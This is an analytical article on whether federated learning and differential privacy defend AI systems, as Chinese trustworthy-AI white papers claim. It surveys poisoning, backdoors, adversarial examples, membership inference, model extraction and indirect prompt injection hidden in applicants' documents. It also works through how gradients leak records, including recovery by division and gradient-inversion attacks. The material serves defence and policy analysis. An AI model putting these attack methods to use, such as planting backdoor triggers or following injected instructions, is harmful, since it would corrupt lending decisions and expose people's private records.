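# Federated learning and differential privacy as defences for AI systems in Chinese trustworthy AI proposals

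## Attacks on AI systems and the two defences in outline

Engineers use federated learning and differential privacy mainly to protect privacy when training AI models on sensitive data. In federated learning, organisations or devices keep their own data and train a shared model by exchanging model updates instead of records. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record or one person's data can change the probability of any output.

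A larger claim for the two techniques dates from August 2021, when the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by the Chinese state think tank CAICT and a research institute of the e-commerce company JD. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese AI White Papers* reports that the paper recommends wider use of federated learning and differential privacy "to strengthen AI systems' capability to withstand cyberattacks". But a cyberattack can be the theft of a database, a doctored loan application that fools a model, or a break-in on the server where the model runs, and a technique that stops one of these may do nothing about the others.

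### How gradients train a model

Suppose four banks want a model that predicts whether a loan applicant will default. Each bank has records of its past borrowers, including who repaid. The model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, and training adjusts them until the predictions fit the known outcomes.

A toy version has two parameters. One multiplies the number of payments a person missed last year, and the other multiplies the number of loans the person has open. The sum is the predicted risk, where 0 means certain repayment and 1 means certain default. The parameters start at 0.2 and 0.1, so a past borrower with two missed payments and one open loan gets a risk of 0.5. This borrower defaulted, so the right answer was 1 and the squared error is 0.25. Calculus gives the gradient, a list with one number per parameter that shows how the error responds when that parameter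 rises slightly. Here the numbers are −2 and −1, so raising either parameter slightly reduces the error, and raising the one for missed payments has twice the effect. The training program raises each parameter by a twentieth of the size of its gradient number, to 0.3 and 0.15. The predicted risk rises to 0.75, and the squared error falls to about 0.06.

Real training averages the gradients of many records and repeats the step many thousands of times, often on models with millions or billions of parameters. The toy example still shows why training interests attackers. A record affects the model only through its gradient, so anyone who can forge records or gradients can steer the model. The gradient (−2, −1) is also proportional to the borrower's record of two missed payments and one loan, so anyone who sees the gradient learns something about the borrower.

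### Attacks on confidentiality

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2. The 2025 edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, control and knowledge. It distinguishes attacks on privacy, integrity and availability, and for generative AI it adds misuse, meaning attempts to get round the restrictions set by a system's owner. Its privacy category includes the theft of a model, which is a business secret rather than personal information. The older security term "confidentiality" covers both kinds of information.

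The simplest attack is to steal the banks' stored data. If the four banks copy their records into one central database, an intruder with an administrator's password can take every borrower's full record before, during or after training, without knowing anything about machine learning. Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that AI systems run on to ordinary cybersecurity taxonomies, but they warn that a model can leak its training data even if the data stayed confidential throughout training.

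Membership inference is one such leak. It happens after training, and the attacker usually needs only query access, meaning the ability to submit inputs to the model and see its answers. The attacker already has somebody's record and wants to know whether the banks trained on it. Training reduces the model's error on the records it uses, so the model tends to fit those records better than others. One effective attack that takes little computation therefore guesses that a record was used in training whenever the model's error on it is below the average for the training data. With an ordinary credit model, this reveals little more than that the person once borrowed from one of the banks, but if the banks had trained only on customers in debt restructuring, it would expose the person's financial trouble.

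Model inversion also targets a finished model through its outputs. The attacker searches for inputs that the model treats as typical of a class, such as near-certain defaulters, to reconstruct features of the training data. Vassilev and colleagues point out that this produces lookalikes rather than the actual records. In attribute inference, a closely related attack, the attacker knows most of a borrower's record and uses the model to fill in a missing item, such as income. Researchers have also reconstructed real training records, but under assumptions that favour the attacker. In one case the attacker knew every other record in the training set, and in another the attacker had the model's parameters. Property inference targets a whole dataset. A competitor might use it to estimate what share of a bank's customers default, without learning about any single customer.

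In model extraction, an attacker copies the model. An attacker who can query the scoring service submits many applications, records the scores and uses them to build a model that performs about as well. Some attackers recover the model's parameters by measuring the hardware, for example its electromagnetic emissions. The banks lose an asset they paid for, and the attacker can study the copy to prepare other attacks.

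All of these attacks except the database theft work on a finished model, and the NIST taxonomy discusses privacy only at that stage. Federated learning also makes attacks possible during training. In gradient inversion, an attacker reconstructs training records from a bank's update. The most obvious potential attacker is whoever runs the server, but anyone who sees the update could do it.

### Attacks on integrity

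Integrity attacks make the model give wrong answers that suit the attacker. At the training stage they are called poisoning, and the attacker corrupts the training data or the updates. Data poisoning requires control of some training records. An employee at one bank could relabel defaulted loans as repaid. A fraud ring outside the bank could do it more slowly, by taking out small loans under a chosen profile and repaying them all, so that the model learns to treat that profile as low risk. Because the labels on those records are true, Vassilev and colleagues call this kind of attack clean-label poisoning. In model poisoning, the attacker changes parameters or updates directly. This is most common in federated learning, where a dishonest bank can send the server any numbers it likes.

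Poisoning that ruins predictions for everybody counts as an attack on availability in the NIST scheme, since the banks can no longer use the model. The banks would probably notice the drop in ordinary accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning changes the answer for a few chosen applicants and barely affects those figures.

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, planted in training, that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, an attacker might add training records in which every applicant who asks for exactly 13,370 yuan repays. The trained model then scores normal applications correctly but approves anyone who asks for that sum. The attacker must tamper with the training data and later put the trigger in an application, and Vassilev and colleagues know of no other class of attack that requires both steps. An attacker can also offer the banks a ready-made model that already contains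 a backdoor. Researchers have shown that some backdoors survive further training by the buyer on clean data.

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong, and making one requires no access to training. A rejected applicant might split one debt into two, shift a date and round an income figure until the score passes the threshold. The real risk of default is the same as before, but the lender now makes a loan it meant to refuse. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate the best alteration from gradients with respect to the input. An attacker who can only query the model works by trial and error, and recent methods against classifiers typically need fewer than a thousand queries.

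Cruder attacks already occur in finance-related fraud. Vassilev and colleagues report that ID.me, an American identity-verification service, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020. The people behind them used masks, deepfakes or other people's pictures to claim unemployment benefits.

Generative AI has added to this part of the list. If the banks let a language model read applicants' documents, an applicant can hide instructions to the model in a bank statement. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection. It works because the model receives data and instructions through the same channel. The attacker needs to control only a document that the model will read.

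### Attacks on the surrounding software

A scoring model runs on servers, relies on software libraries, and is accessed through passwords and network interfaces. Attackers can target any of these at any stage by using a vulnerability, a stolen credential or an open port. They can, for example, steal a database, replace the model or make the service unavailable.

CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance that builds on the 2021 white paper, gives a current example. Many organisations in China have run DeepSeek's models with Ollama, a popular tool for running language models on one's own machines. CAICT warns that Ollama opened a network port with no authentication by default. An outsider who found the port could extract sensitive material, feed in false information or knock out the service. These attacks don't exploit the way a model learns, and a bank would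 prevent them with a firewall rule and a password.

Attacks on software and attacks on models sometimes overlap. Tampering with the training code both attacks software and poisons the model, and NIST includes it as a supply-chain attack.

### How Chinese classifications compare

Chinese bodies use much the same names for these attacks. The *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* (2019) from TC260, the national committee for information security standards, separates traditional cyberattacks such as denial of service from attacks aimed specifically at AI. It defines an adversarial example much as NIST does, as a subtle interference with the input that makes the model give a wrong output with high confidence. The guide to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *2026 第二届大学生人工智能安全竞赛* (2026), an AI security contest for students, lists backdoors, data poisoning, model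 inversion and privacy theft, and includes finance among the sectors.

TC260 groups the dangers differently, by the part of the system where they arise: algorithms and models, data and privacy, infrastructure, and applications. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025 uses a similar grouping. Carnegie Endowment (2025) says that the framework is not binding, but that the country's internet regulator guided the work and it may indicate what future standards will contain. According to the summary in Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), the framework places adversarial attacks among technical issues, and both poisoning and privacy leakage among data risks. NIST separates poisoning from privacy leakage because poisoning damages the model's behaviour, while leakage exposes its training data.

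The difference matters for the claim about cyberattacks. Specialists in federated learning distinguish techniques that keep data secret from those that protect it from tampering, but a reader could easily miss this distinction under a heading like "data security". *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya et al., 2025), a survey of more than 200 papers, puts differential privacy among the privacy-preserving techniques and treats defences against poisoning as a separate family.

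### The two defences

Federated learning moves training to the organisations that hold the data. A server sends the current scoring model to its clients, the four banks. Each bank trains the model for a while on its own borrowers' records and returns an update, either a gradient or the changed parameters. The server combines the four updates into a new model, sends it out and starts the next round. Nobody builds a central database of borrowers that a thief could steal. Each bank must still guard its own records, however, and each can now alter the shared model through the updates it sends.

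In differential privacy, the training program usually caps the influence of each borrower's gradient and adds random noise to the total. The probability of producing any particular model is then nearly the same whether or not one borrower's data is used, so someone who studies the finished model can learn little about whether that borrower was included. The noise generally makes the model somewhat less accurate. The guarantee covers only the outputs of training, so it does not protect the original records from an intruder who gets into a bank's database.

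### What to ask of a defence

Whether a technique protects an AI system depends on who the attacker is. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists what each party can do. A participant can corrupt its updates and observe the shared model. The server can manipulate the shared model, and it can inspect each update unless the system uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates. Outsiders can intercept traffic or query the finished service. Protection also depends on whether a party is honest-but-curious, meaning that it follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from what it sees, or is willing to break the protocol.

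Vassilev and colleagues write that differential privacy limits membership inference and data reconstruction but gives no guarantee against model extraction. They expect it to help only "to some extent" against model poisoning.

Defences also differ in whether their protection is proved, measured or assumed. Differential privacy comes with a proof, but the limit it proves can be weak, and practitioners often choose weak settings to preserve accuracy. Most other defences in machine learning are tested by attacking the system and counting the failures. Defences supported only by such tests have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues cite one team that broke 13 published defences against adversarial examples by designing attacks specifically for each one. Assumptions are the easiest to overlook. For example, if the four banks rely on the server's operator not to look at their updates, no proof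 or test protects them if the operator does look.

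## What the Chinese documents recommend, and against which attacks

CAICT and JD Explore Academy, a JD research institute, discuss privacy and the stability of AI systems in separate parts of their 2021 white paper. They recommend federated learning and differential privacy in the part on privacy, and other techniques against attacks that make a model misbehave.

### The 2021 white paper

The part on stability covers poisoning, backdoors and adversarial examples. The remedies there are anomaly detection, adversarial training, pruning and backdoor detection.

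Anomaly detection searches the training data for records that do not fit the rest. The four banks could use it to look for the forged borrowers who all asked for exactly 13,370 yuan and all repaid. In adversarial training, engineers alter inputs the way an attacker would, attach the correct answers and also train the model on them. For a scoring model, these inputs would include many applications with split debts and rounded incomes. Pruning removes the parts of a model that do little on normal inputs, because a backdoor may depend on them. Backdoor detection looks for signs of a trigger in the model or its inputs.

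In the part on privacy, CAICT and JD's institute recommend differential privacy and federated learning against model inversion and membership inference. Only differential privacy limits what an outsider can learn by querying the finished model. A model trained by federated learning can be queried like any other, so federated learning helps only by letting the banks train the model without a central database.

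The white paper's overall scheme also separates reliability from privacy. Its five characteristics of trustworthy AI include both "reliable and controllable" and "data protection", as Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, reports in MacroPolo's *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021). Sheehan found that the scheme almost exactly matched one from the consulting firm Deloitte and came close to the OECD's definition.

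### CSET's summary

CSET's abstract omits the distinction, presenting the two privacy techniques as a way to withstand cyberattacks in general. It mentions none of the remedies for manipulation, although CAICT and JD's institute list stability first among AI's core issues in their preface. CSET (2023) repeated the abstract's sentence in its overview of seven translated Chinese white papers, which people may read without opening the full translation.

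The sentence is defensible if "cyberattack" includes the theft of data. Someone who extracts borrowers' records from a credit model has attacked the system, and a bank that makes this harder has improved its security. Chinese official usage supports this broad reading. TC260, the standards committee, defined AI security in 2019 as part of cybersecurity, and its definition covers confidentiality and privacy as well as integrity and robustness. A translator's note to the English edition also points out that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security".

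Most readers, however, will take "withstand cyberattacks" to mean that the system keeps working properly during an attack. The white paper's remedies for that are in its section on stability. A bank that relied on the abstract could adopt both privacy techniques and mistakenly believe it had dealt with forged training records and doctored loan applications.

### Earlier advice from TC260 and CAICT

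TC260 wrote its 2019 white paper to plan future standards. Its list of security technologies that need standards includes, as separate items, federated learning, privacy-preserving machine learning, the detection of biased data, the detection of face-swapping and resistance to adversarial examples. TC260 does not name any attack that federated learning should stop. Federated learning is also not among the seven standards that TC260 wanted first, which cover subjects such as datasets, data labelling and open-source software.

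TC260 recommends filtering training data to defend against poisoning. It warns that poisoning works best on systems that keep learning from new data, such as spam filters and recommendation systems. TC260's example of protection against adversarial examples is AdvBox, a toolset from the Chinese internet company Baidu. AdvBox attacks a model with altered inputs to find its weaknesses, then retrains the model on such inputs. It also changes each incoming input in several ways and treats the input as adversarial if the model's predictions differ too much. None of these steps uses federated learning or differential privacy.

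CAICT's security institute published a much fuller account in December 2020. *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）* ("AI Security Framework"; Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2020) sets out what companies should do about each kind of attack. Baidu, Tencent, the security company 360, the start-up RealAI and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences helped to write it.

The framework adapts a five-level scale from conventional cybersecurity that Robert M. Lee, an analyst at the security training organisation SANS, published in 2015. The levels are secure design, passive defence, active defence, threat intelligence and lawful action against attackers, and each builds on the one before. At the first level, Wei and colleagues recommend adversarial training to make algorithms more robust. To improve data confidentiality, they recommend differential privacy, federated learning and homomorphic encryption, which allows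 computation on encrypted data. They judged that the techniques available in 2020 could support only the first two levels.

The detailed advice has four parts, on operations, algorithms, data and platforms. The table shows which remedies Wei and colleagues give for each danger.

| Danger | Main remedies | Part of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | Adversarial training, random noise, detection of altered inputs, cleaning of inputs | Algorithms, operations, data |
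| Backdoors | Backdoor detection, cleaning of inputs to destroy the trigger | Operations, data |
| Poisoned training data | Removal of abnormal records, labels that reveal tampering, a cap on each user's data | Data, algorithms |
| Disclosure of private data | Differential privacy, federated learning, encrypted computation, trusted execution environments | Data |
| Membership inference through queries | Limits on the number and frequency of queries | Operations |
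| Model extraction | Limits on queries, hidden watermarks that help to prove a theft | Operations, algorithms |
| Flaws in AI software | Code audits, automated testing with malformed inputs, isolated environments | Platforms |

Poisoning and disclosure both fall partly under data, but their remedies have separate headings. Federated learning and differential privacy come under privacy computing, the Chinese umbrella term for techniques that compute on data without disclosing it. The removal of poisoned records comes under the cleaning of problem data. In one cleaning method that Wei and colleagues describe, engineers train a model on the suspect data, examine how it represents each record internally, and remove the records that stand out.

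That method requires access to the records. In federated learning the server never receives them, so it cannot check all four banks' records together. Each bank would have to check its own data, and a dishonest bank would have no reason to do so.

Wei and colleagues came close to describing this problem in their opening chapter. They warned that federated learning leads more institutions with different goals and rules to develop AI together, which makes security risks in design and development more complex and harder to detect. For example, one bank might verify every label in its data while another buys labelled records from a contractor. They did not return to this warning in the later passages that recommend federated learning for privacy.

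The framework also shows why prevention mattered so much for privacy. Researchers had built detectors for adversarial examples and backdoors, although these detectors had serious weaknesses. One backdoor detector needed a sample of the poisoned data, which a defender seldom has. Another needed a lot of computation and failed against large triggers or backdoors with several target answers. But Wei and colleagues reported that there was still little research on detecting membership inference, data reconstruction and model extraction, because few public tools for these attacks existed. A company could still limit queries, as the Chinese AI companies iFlytek and SenseTime did on their public platforms, or reduce what an attacker could steal.

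Wei and colleagues treat conventional break-ins separately, recommending code audits, quick repairs and isolated environments to deal with software flaws. In September 2020, for example, the security company 360 disclosed 24 vulnerabilities in TensorFlow, Google's open-source software for building machine learning models. A bank using vulnerable software needs these measures just as much when it trains a federated model as when it trains on a central database.

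### Credit scoring and self-driving cars

Wei and colleagues give advice for several industries, and their choice of techniques depends on the risks in each industry. In credit scoring, the first risk they name is a data leak when a lender and a data supplier build a model together. Usually, at least one of them must let its data leave its own systems, and even in a closed environment run by a third party, somebody can photograph the screen. They also warn that useful data is scattered across institutions that cannot share it, and that lenders may break the rules on financial data.

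Federated learning suits all three problems, and the framework recommends it together with two cryptographic techniques. Secure multi-party computation lets several institutions calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. Private lookup lets a bank ask another company about a customer without revealing who the customer is. Wei and colleagues note that private lookup assumes an honest-but-curious party, but they don't state this assumption for federated learning, where it also matters.

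The chapter's list of dangers in credit scoring omits applicants who game the model and lenders who poison it, though both are obvious threats to a system meant to refuse bad loans. A lender guided only by this chapter would protect its borrowers' records reasonably well but leave the scoring model open to manipulation.

The chapter on self-driving cars, by contrast, covers dangers such as jammed sensors, wrongly labelled training data and adversarial examples in the street. At the Black Hat security conference in 2018, Baidu's security team showed that a specially made picture on the back of a vehicle could hide the vehicle from a self-driving car's detection system. Wei and colleagues recommend adversarial training, encryption of the model, several kinds of sensor that can be checked against one another, and a way to stop the car safely. They do not recommend federated learning or differential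 privacy.

The two privacy techniques may have become so prominent in policy papers partly because companies could already buy products that used them, which gave think tanks something practical to recommend. Wei and colleagues searched an academic search engine in November 2020 and found 17,370 papers on adversarial examples and 13,100 on data poisoning, against 5,881 on federated learning and 3,940 on differentially private machine learning. Yet the two privacy techniques, along with deepfake detection, had moved fastest into commercial use, while defences against adversarial examples were still moving from research to products.

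Some of the contributors also had products to sell. Tencent and RealAI helped to write the framework, which names both as suppliers of federated learning. It also names JD's technology business as a supplier, and JD's research institute co-wrote the 2021 white paper. These commercial interests are a reason to look closely at the documents' claims for federated learning, though they don't make the advice wrong.

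### The limits of federated learning

In the 2020 framework's chapter on credit scoring, Wei and colleagues write that federated learning eliminates the danger of a data leak because financial institutions send out no original data. It is true that they send out no original data, but a leak is still possible because they send model updates, which are exposed to gradient inversion.

The white paper that CAICT and JD's institute published seven months later, in 2021, corrects the earlier claim. It acknowledges that federated learning can leak local data and, in the most important change to the advice, recommends combining it with differential privacy. Differential privacy limits what the updates or the finished model reveal, depending on where the banks add the noise.

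The white paper even suggests that federated learning may weaken privacy. It bases this on theory from *Tighter Generalization Bounds for Iterative Differentially Private Learning Algorithms* (He, Wang and Tao, 2020). That paper is mainly about the link between differential privacy and a model's ability to handle new data, but it also covers how privacy loss builds up during training.

Training proceeds in many steps, and each step uses the data again. Suppose that each step satisfies differential privacy with a small epsilon, the number that limits how much one record can change the probability of any output. An attacker who sees the results of many steps can combine them, so the epsilon for the whole process is larger. A simple limit is the sum: a thousand steps with an epsilon of 0.01 each give at most 10. He and colleagues also use a formula that usually gives a much lower limit when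 there are many steps with a small epsilon. For T steps with the same epsilon, ε, the total is at most

ε′ = Tε(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) + ε√(2T ln(1/d))

Here d is a small probability that the user chooses, and it adds to delta, the second number in the guarantee. If ε is 0.01 and d is one in 100,000, the limit is about 0.48 after 100 steps and about 1.57 after 1,000, so ten times as many steps raise the limit a little more than threefold. The formula for epsilon was already known, but He and colleagues obtained a smaller value for delta.

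They then apply this reasoning to a form of federated learning that already includes differential privacy. In each round, the server picks some clients at random, clips their updates, averages them and adds random noise. The resulting limit on privacy loss rises with the number of rounds and the share of clients in each round.

This does not prove that federated learning weakens privacy. He and colleagues derive a limit of the same form for a method in which one party trains on all the data and adds noise at every step. Privacy loss builds up in both cases, and they do not compare the two. Their results are also upper limits, which guarantee that the loss will not exceed a certain amount but cannot show that a loss of that size occurs.

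A better argument for the white paper's suggestion is that federated learning exposes more of the training process to more people. A bank that trains a model alone can keep every intermediate version secret and release only the last one. In federated learning, the clients receive a new version of the model in each round, and the server may see every client's update. Whether this exposure outweighs the benefit of keeping the records at the banks depends on whom the banks distrust. Federated learning helps if they mainly fear an intruder in a central database, but if they fear the server's operator or one another, it gives those parties new information to study.

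### Whether companies must follow the advice

None of the three documents from 2019 to 2021 requires companies to use federated learning or differential privacy, but the bodies behind them have some influence. CAICT belongs to China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and, according to MacroPolo, often represents the ministry's position. The ministry's cybersecurity bureau guided the work on the 2020 framework. Wei and colleagues nevertheless offer the framework as a reference for companies that want to improve their security gradually.

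CAICT can also influence companies through testing. In April 2021 it opened its first official evaluation programme for trustworthy AI and invited Chinese companies to submit their products. Sheehan expected the early tests to be crude because many of the concepts were still vague, but thought the tests could become an important part of Chinese AI governance.

TC260 has a more direct route, since it prepares national standards for information security, but its 2019 white paper was only a proposal from its big data working group. It was written by 29 institutions, including Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent and IBM's Chinese subsidiary. At that time TC260 listed only two projects on AI security in general, both of them research studies. The related standards it had issued or begun to draft covered particular products, such as iris scanners, fingerprint readers, vehicle electronics and smart door locks.

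When Wei and colleagues wrote in late 2020, there was more legal pressure in China to protect data than to prevent the manipulation of models. The legislature was considering drafts of the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, and financial institutions already faced detailed rules on how they collected, transferred and used personal data. A bank therefore had a legal reason to consider federated learning even if it gave little thought to attacks on its models. Work on manipulation was at an earlier stage, with the China Communications Standards Association, an industry body, drafting requirements and test methods for how well face recognition systems resist adversarial attacks.

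The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 still groups poisoning with privacy leakage, as TC260 did in 2019 when it called for research on threats to AI datasets.

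## How federated learning works and what its updates reveal

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced federated learning in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016) as a way to train models on data from phones without copying the data to a data centre. They wanted to use data such as photos and typed text, which can include passwords. According to Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues, developers still use the 2016 paper's training method, federated averaging, more than any other.

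### One round of federated averaging

At the start of a round, the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current model. Each client splits its records into small batches. It computes the average gradient for one batch, adjusts its copy of the model and goes on to the next batch. It may go through all its records several times before it sends the changed parameters back. The server then averages the clients' parameters, giving more weight to clients with more records:

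w = (n₁/n)w₁ + (n₂/n)w₂ + … + (n_K/n)w_K

Here K is the number of clients in the round, w₁ stands for the parameters that client 1 sends back, n₁ is the number of records client 1 holds, and n is the total number of records held by all K clients.

Suppose the server picks three of the four banks and sends them the toy credit model, with 0.2 as the parameter for missed payments and 0.1 as the parameter for open loans. After training on their own borrowers, the banks return these values:

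| Bank | Records | Missed payments | Open loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| B | 3,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| C | 6,000 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Weighted average | 10,000 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

Bank C has 60% of the records, so its parameters get 60% of the weight. For missed payments, the server computes 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.24. It sends out the new model, 0.24 and 0.16, at the start of the next round.

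The number of steps a client takes before it reports back affects both speed and privacy. If Bank A uses batches of 50 records and goes through its data five times, it adjusts the model 100 times per round. In single-step training, the simplest variant, each client computes one gradient and returns it immediately. McMahan and colleagues found that federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than single-step training, which helps when phones have slow or expensive connections.

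Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks does not always work. McMahan and colleagues tested it with two networks that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on a different set of 600 images. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same parameters, it had a much lower error on the full dataset than either network alone. Federated averaging benefits from this effect because all clients start each round from the same model.

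### Horizontal and vertical federated learning

The four banks hold the same kinds of information about different people. Yang Qiang and his colleagues called this horizontal federated learning in their 2019 article *Federated Machine Learning: Concept and Applications*. Yang's team at the Chinese online bank WeBank also developed the FATE platform. In vertical federated learning, the participants hold different information about the same people. A bank might know how its customers repay loans, while an online shop knows what the same customers buy and return. The lender and data supplier in the 2020 framework by Wei and colleagues are in this position.

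Vertical training works differently, because no participant has a complete record to train on. The bank and the shop first match their common customers with a cryptographic protocol that hides all the others. For each common customer, they then each compute the part of the score that depends on their own data. If the bank's part is 0.4 and the shop's is 0.1, the predicted risk is 0.5. The bank knows whether the customer defaulted, so it can compute the error, but the shop also needs the error to adjust its own parameters. An unencrypted error would reveal to the shop whether the customer defaulted, because the prediction is too low for customers who defaulted and too high for those who did not. Yang and colleagues therefore have the participants exchange these values in encrypted form.

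The rest of this section is about horizontal federated learning.

### What leaving the data in place protects

Because the records stay at the banks, an intruder on the server finds only the shared model and perhaps some recent updates. The server can delete each update after using it. McMahan and colleagues point out that an update can never contain more information about the data than the data itself, and generally contains much less.

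They wrote that clients still need to trust the server to some extent, and gave an example of an update that leaks information. If a simple text model has a separate parameter for each word, a phone's gradient is zero for every word its owner has not typed, so the server can tell exactly which words the owner used.

Federated averaging on its own has no mathematical privacy guarantee. Its protection depends on the model, the data and the number of training steps, and researchers have to measure that protection by testing attacks against it.

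Clients must still guard their own records, and phones and sensors are often easier to attack than banks. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, list theft, tampered firmware and missing security updates among the dangers to these devices. They also warn that gateways attract attackers because each one collects model updates from many devices.

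### Recovering a record by division

For some models, an attacker can recover a record from a gradient with a single division. Some descriptions of federated learning still treat updates as harmless. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues introduce the technique by writing that updates do not reflect private information about users, although their survey also covers attacks that extract such information.

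Take the toy credit model and add a bias, a parameter that the model adds to every score whatever the borrower's data. If x₁ is the number of missed payments and x₂ the number of open loans, the predicted risk is

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b

A small rise in w₁ changes the prediction by x₁ times as much, while a small rise in b changes it by exactly as much. If L is the error, the chain rule of calculus therefore gives

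∂L/∂w₁ = (∂L/∂z) · x₁

∂L/∂w₂ = (∂L/∂z) · x₂

∂L/∂b = ∂L/∂z

All three lines contain the unknown factor ∂L/∂z, so it cancels when the attacker divides each of the first two by the third, leaving x₁ and x₂, the borrower's record. The attacker does not need to know the prediction or whether the borrower repaid. The method fails only when ∂L/∂z is zero and the record therefore has no effect on training at that point.

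In the earlier example, a borrower with two missed payments and one open loan produced a gradient of (−2, −1) for the weights. If the bias starts at zero, its gradient is −1. Dividing −2 and −1 by −1 gives 2 and 1, the borrower's data.

The same division works in a large neural network if its first layer is fully connected, meaning that each neuron receives the whole input. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, proved that an attacker can compute the input to any fully connected layer from the gradient for a single example, whatever the rest of the network looks like. The only condition is again that the relevant gradients are not all zero.

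Batches make this harder because the client sends only the average gradient. Suppose the batch also includes a second borrower, who had no missed payments and four open loans, and who repaid. The model predicts a risk of 0.4, so this borrower's gradient is (0, 3.2) and the bias gradient is 0.8. The averages for the two borrowers are (−1, 1.1) and −0.1. Dividing the average gradient by the average bias gradient now gives ten missed payments and minus eleven open loans. This is five times the first record minus four times the second, and it describes neither borrower.

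The multipliers in such a mixture always add up to one (here, 5 − 4 = 1). *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (Bouros and Liavas, 2026) uses this fact to narrow the search for the original inputs.

Another way to separate the records relies on ReLU, a rule in many neural networks that sets a neuron's output to zero unless its weighted sum is positive. A record that leaves a neuron at zero adds nothing to that neuron's gradient. If only one record in a batch activates a neuron, division at that neuron therefore recovers the record exactly, however many others are in the batch.

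### Searching for data that fits the gradient

Networks that process images usually begin with other kinds of layers, so division recovers only internal features, not the picture. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) describes a more general method. The attacker starts with random noise and a random label, and computes the gradient that this fake example would produce. They then alter the fake example step by step to bring its gradient closer to the client's. When the two gradients match, the fake example usually looks almost identical to the client's data.

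Zhu and colleagues recovered images of up to 64 × 64 pixels and batches of up to eight. They used networks with random parameters, as at the start of training, and replaced ReLU with the smoother function their method needed. The least demanding defence they found was to set small gradient values to zero. When a client zeroed more than about 20% of the values, the recovered images were unrecognisable.

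Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning To Invert*, trained a separate model on other data to reconstruct inputs from gradients. The model broke existing defences, including those that compress gradients. An attacker can train such a model on gradients that have already gone through the defence, so that it learns to reconstruct inputs from the information that remains.

Geiping and colleagues improved the search by comparing only the direction of the two gradients and ignoring their length, because gradients become very short as a model improves but their direction still carries information. They also favoured images without abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. With this method, they reconstructed recognisable photos from the gradients of ResNet-152, a trained network with 152 layers. The amount that leaked varied between pictures. Two photos of fish came out clearly, while one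 of a black swan revealed almost nothing.

Geiping and colleagues then tried to reconstruct images in two harder cases. When a client averaged the gradients of 100 small images, most of the reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a few still showed what was in the picture. When a client trained on a single image for 100 steps before sending its update, the reconstruction was as good as after one step. They concluded that only differential privacy could guarantee security.

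Other researchers soon questioned how realistic such experiments were. Hatamizadeh, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Do Gradient Inversion Attacks Make Federated Learning Unsafe?*, studied networks with batch normalisation, which adjusts values inside the network using averages that the clients update as they train. They found the published attacks impractical against such clients, but developed one that worked.

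### How much leaks in realistic training

The most detailed case against the threat is *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a critical survey whose title stands for "systematisation of knowledge". It argues that earlier experiments made the attacker's work too easy, especially by letting clients take only one training step. After several steps, an update is a sum of gradients that the client computed on slightly different versions of the model, so the attacker no longer has an exact gradient to match.

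Du and colleagues tested two strong attacks on small images and scored how much each result differed visually from the original. Zero means identical, and anything above 0.1 means unrecognisable. With a batch of four images, the more traditional attack scored 0.02 after one local step, 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight. The other attack, which used an image generator to make its guesses realistic, kept working for slightly more steps. From four steps on, both attacks failed on batches of four and eight images. They also failed when the client divided its data into several small batches, even if the attacker knew the batch size and the other training settings. Du and colleagues stopped at ten steps, but a real client with thousands of records would take many more.

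This is compatible with the 100 steps in *Inverting Gradients* because the experiments were different. Geiping and colleagues used a single image, so every step added information about the same picture. They also assumed the attacker knew the number of steps and could include them in the search. With several images, the attacker has to work out both how the model changed along the way and which image each contribution came from.

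The attacks also worked less well on large inputs and in later stages of training. In single-step training, they worked well only on images smaller than 64 × 64 pixels in batches of fewer than 30. In tests of nine image networks over 100 rounds, recognisable pictures leaked only in the early rounds. For one network, most of the risk was gone after about 15 rounds. Even successful attacks often missed the private part of a picture. For example, they reproduced the outline of a clock without the correct time, or the background of a sign without its text.

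Du and colleagues also found that clients could protect themselves by rounding their updates. In one experiment, storing each value with only two bits stopped all three attacks tested and reduced accuracy by no more than 5%. One of the attacks was designed for altered gradients, but the test did not include the learned attack by Wu and colleagues. An attacker who prepares for rounding may do better.

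A larger gap is that Du and colleagues tested only attacks that search for matching images. They underestimated division, dismissing it as a minor threat because they believed a server that follows the protocol could use it to recover only a single image from a shallow network. By 2024 other researchers had used the structure of gradients to recover batches of about 25 images exactly, and work in 2026 raised that limit much further.

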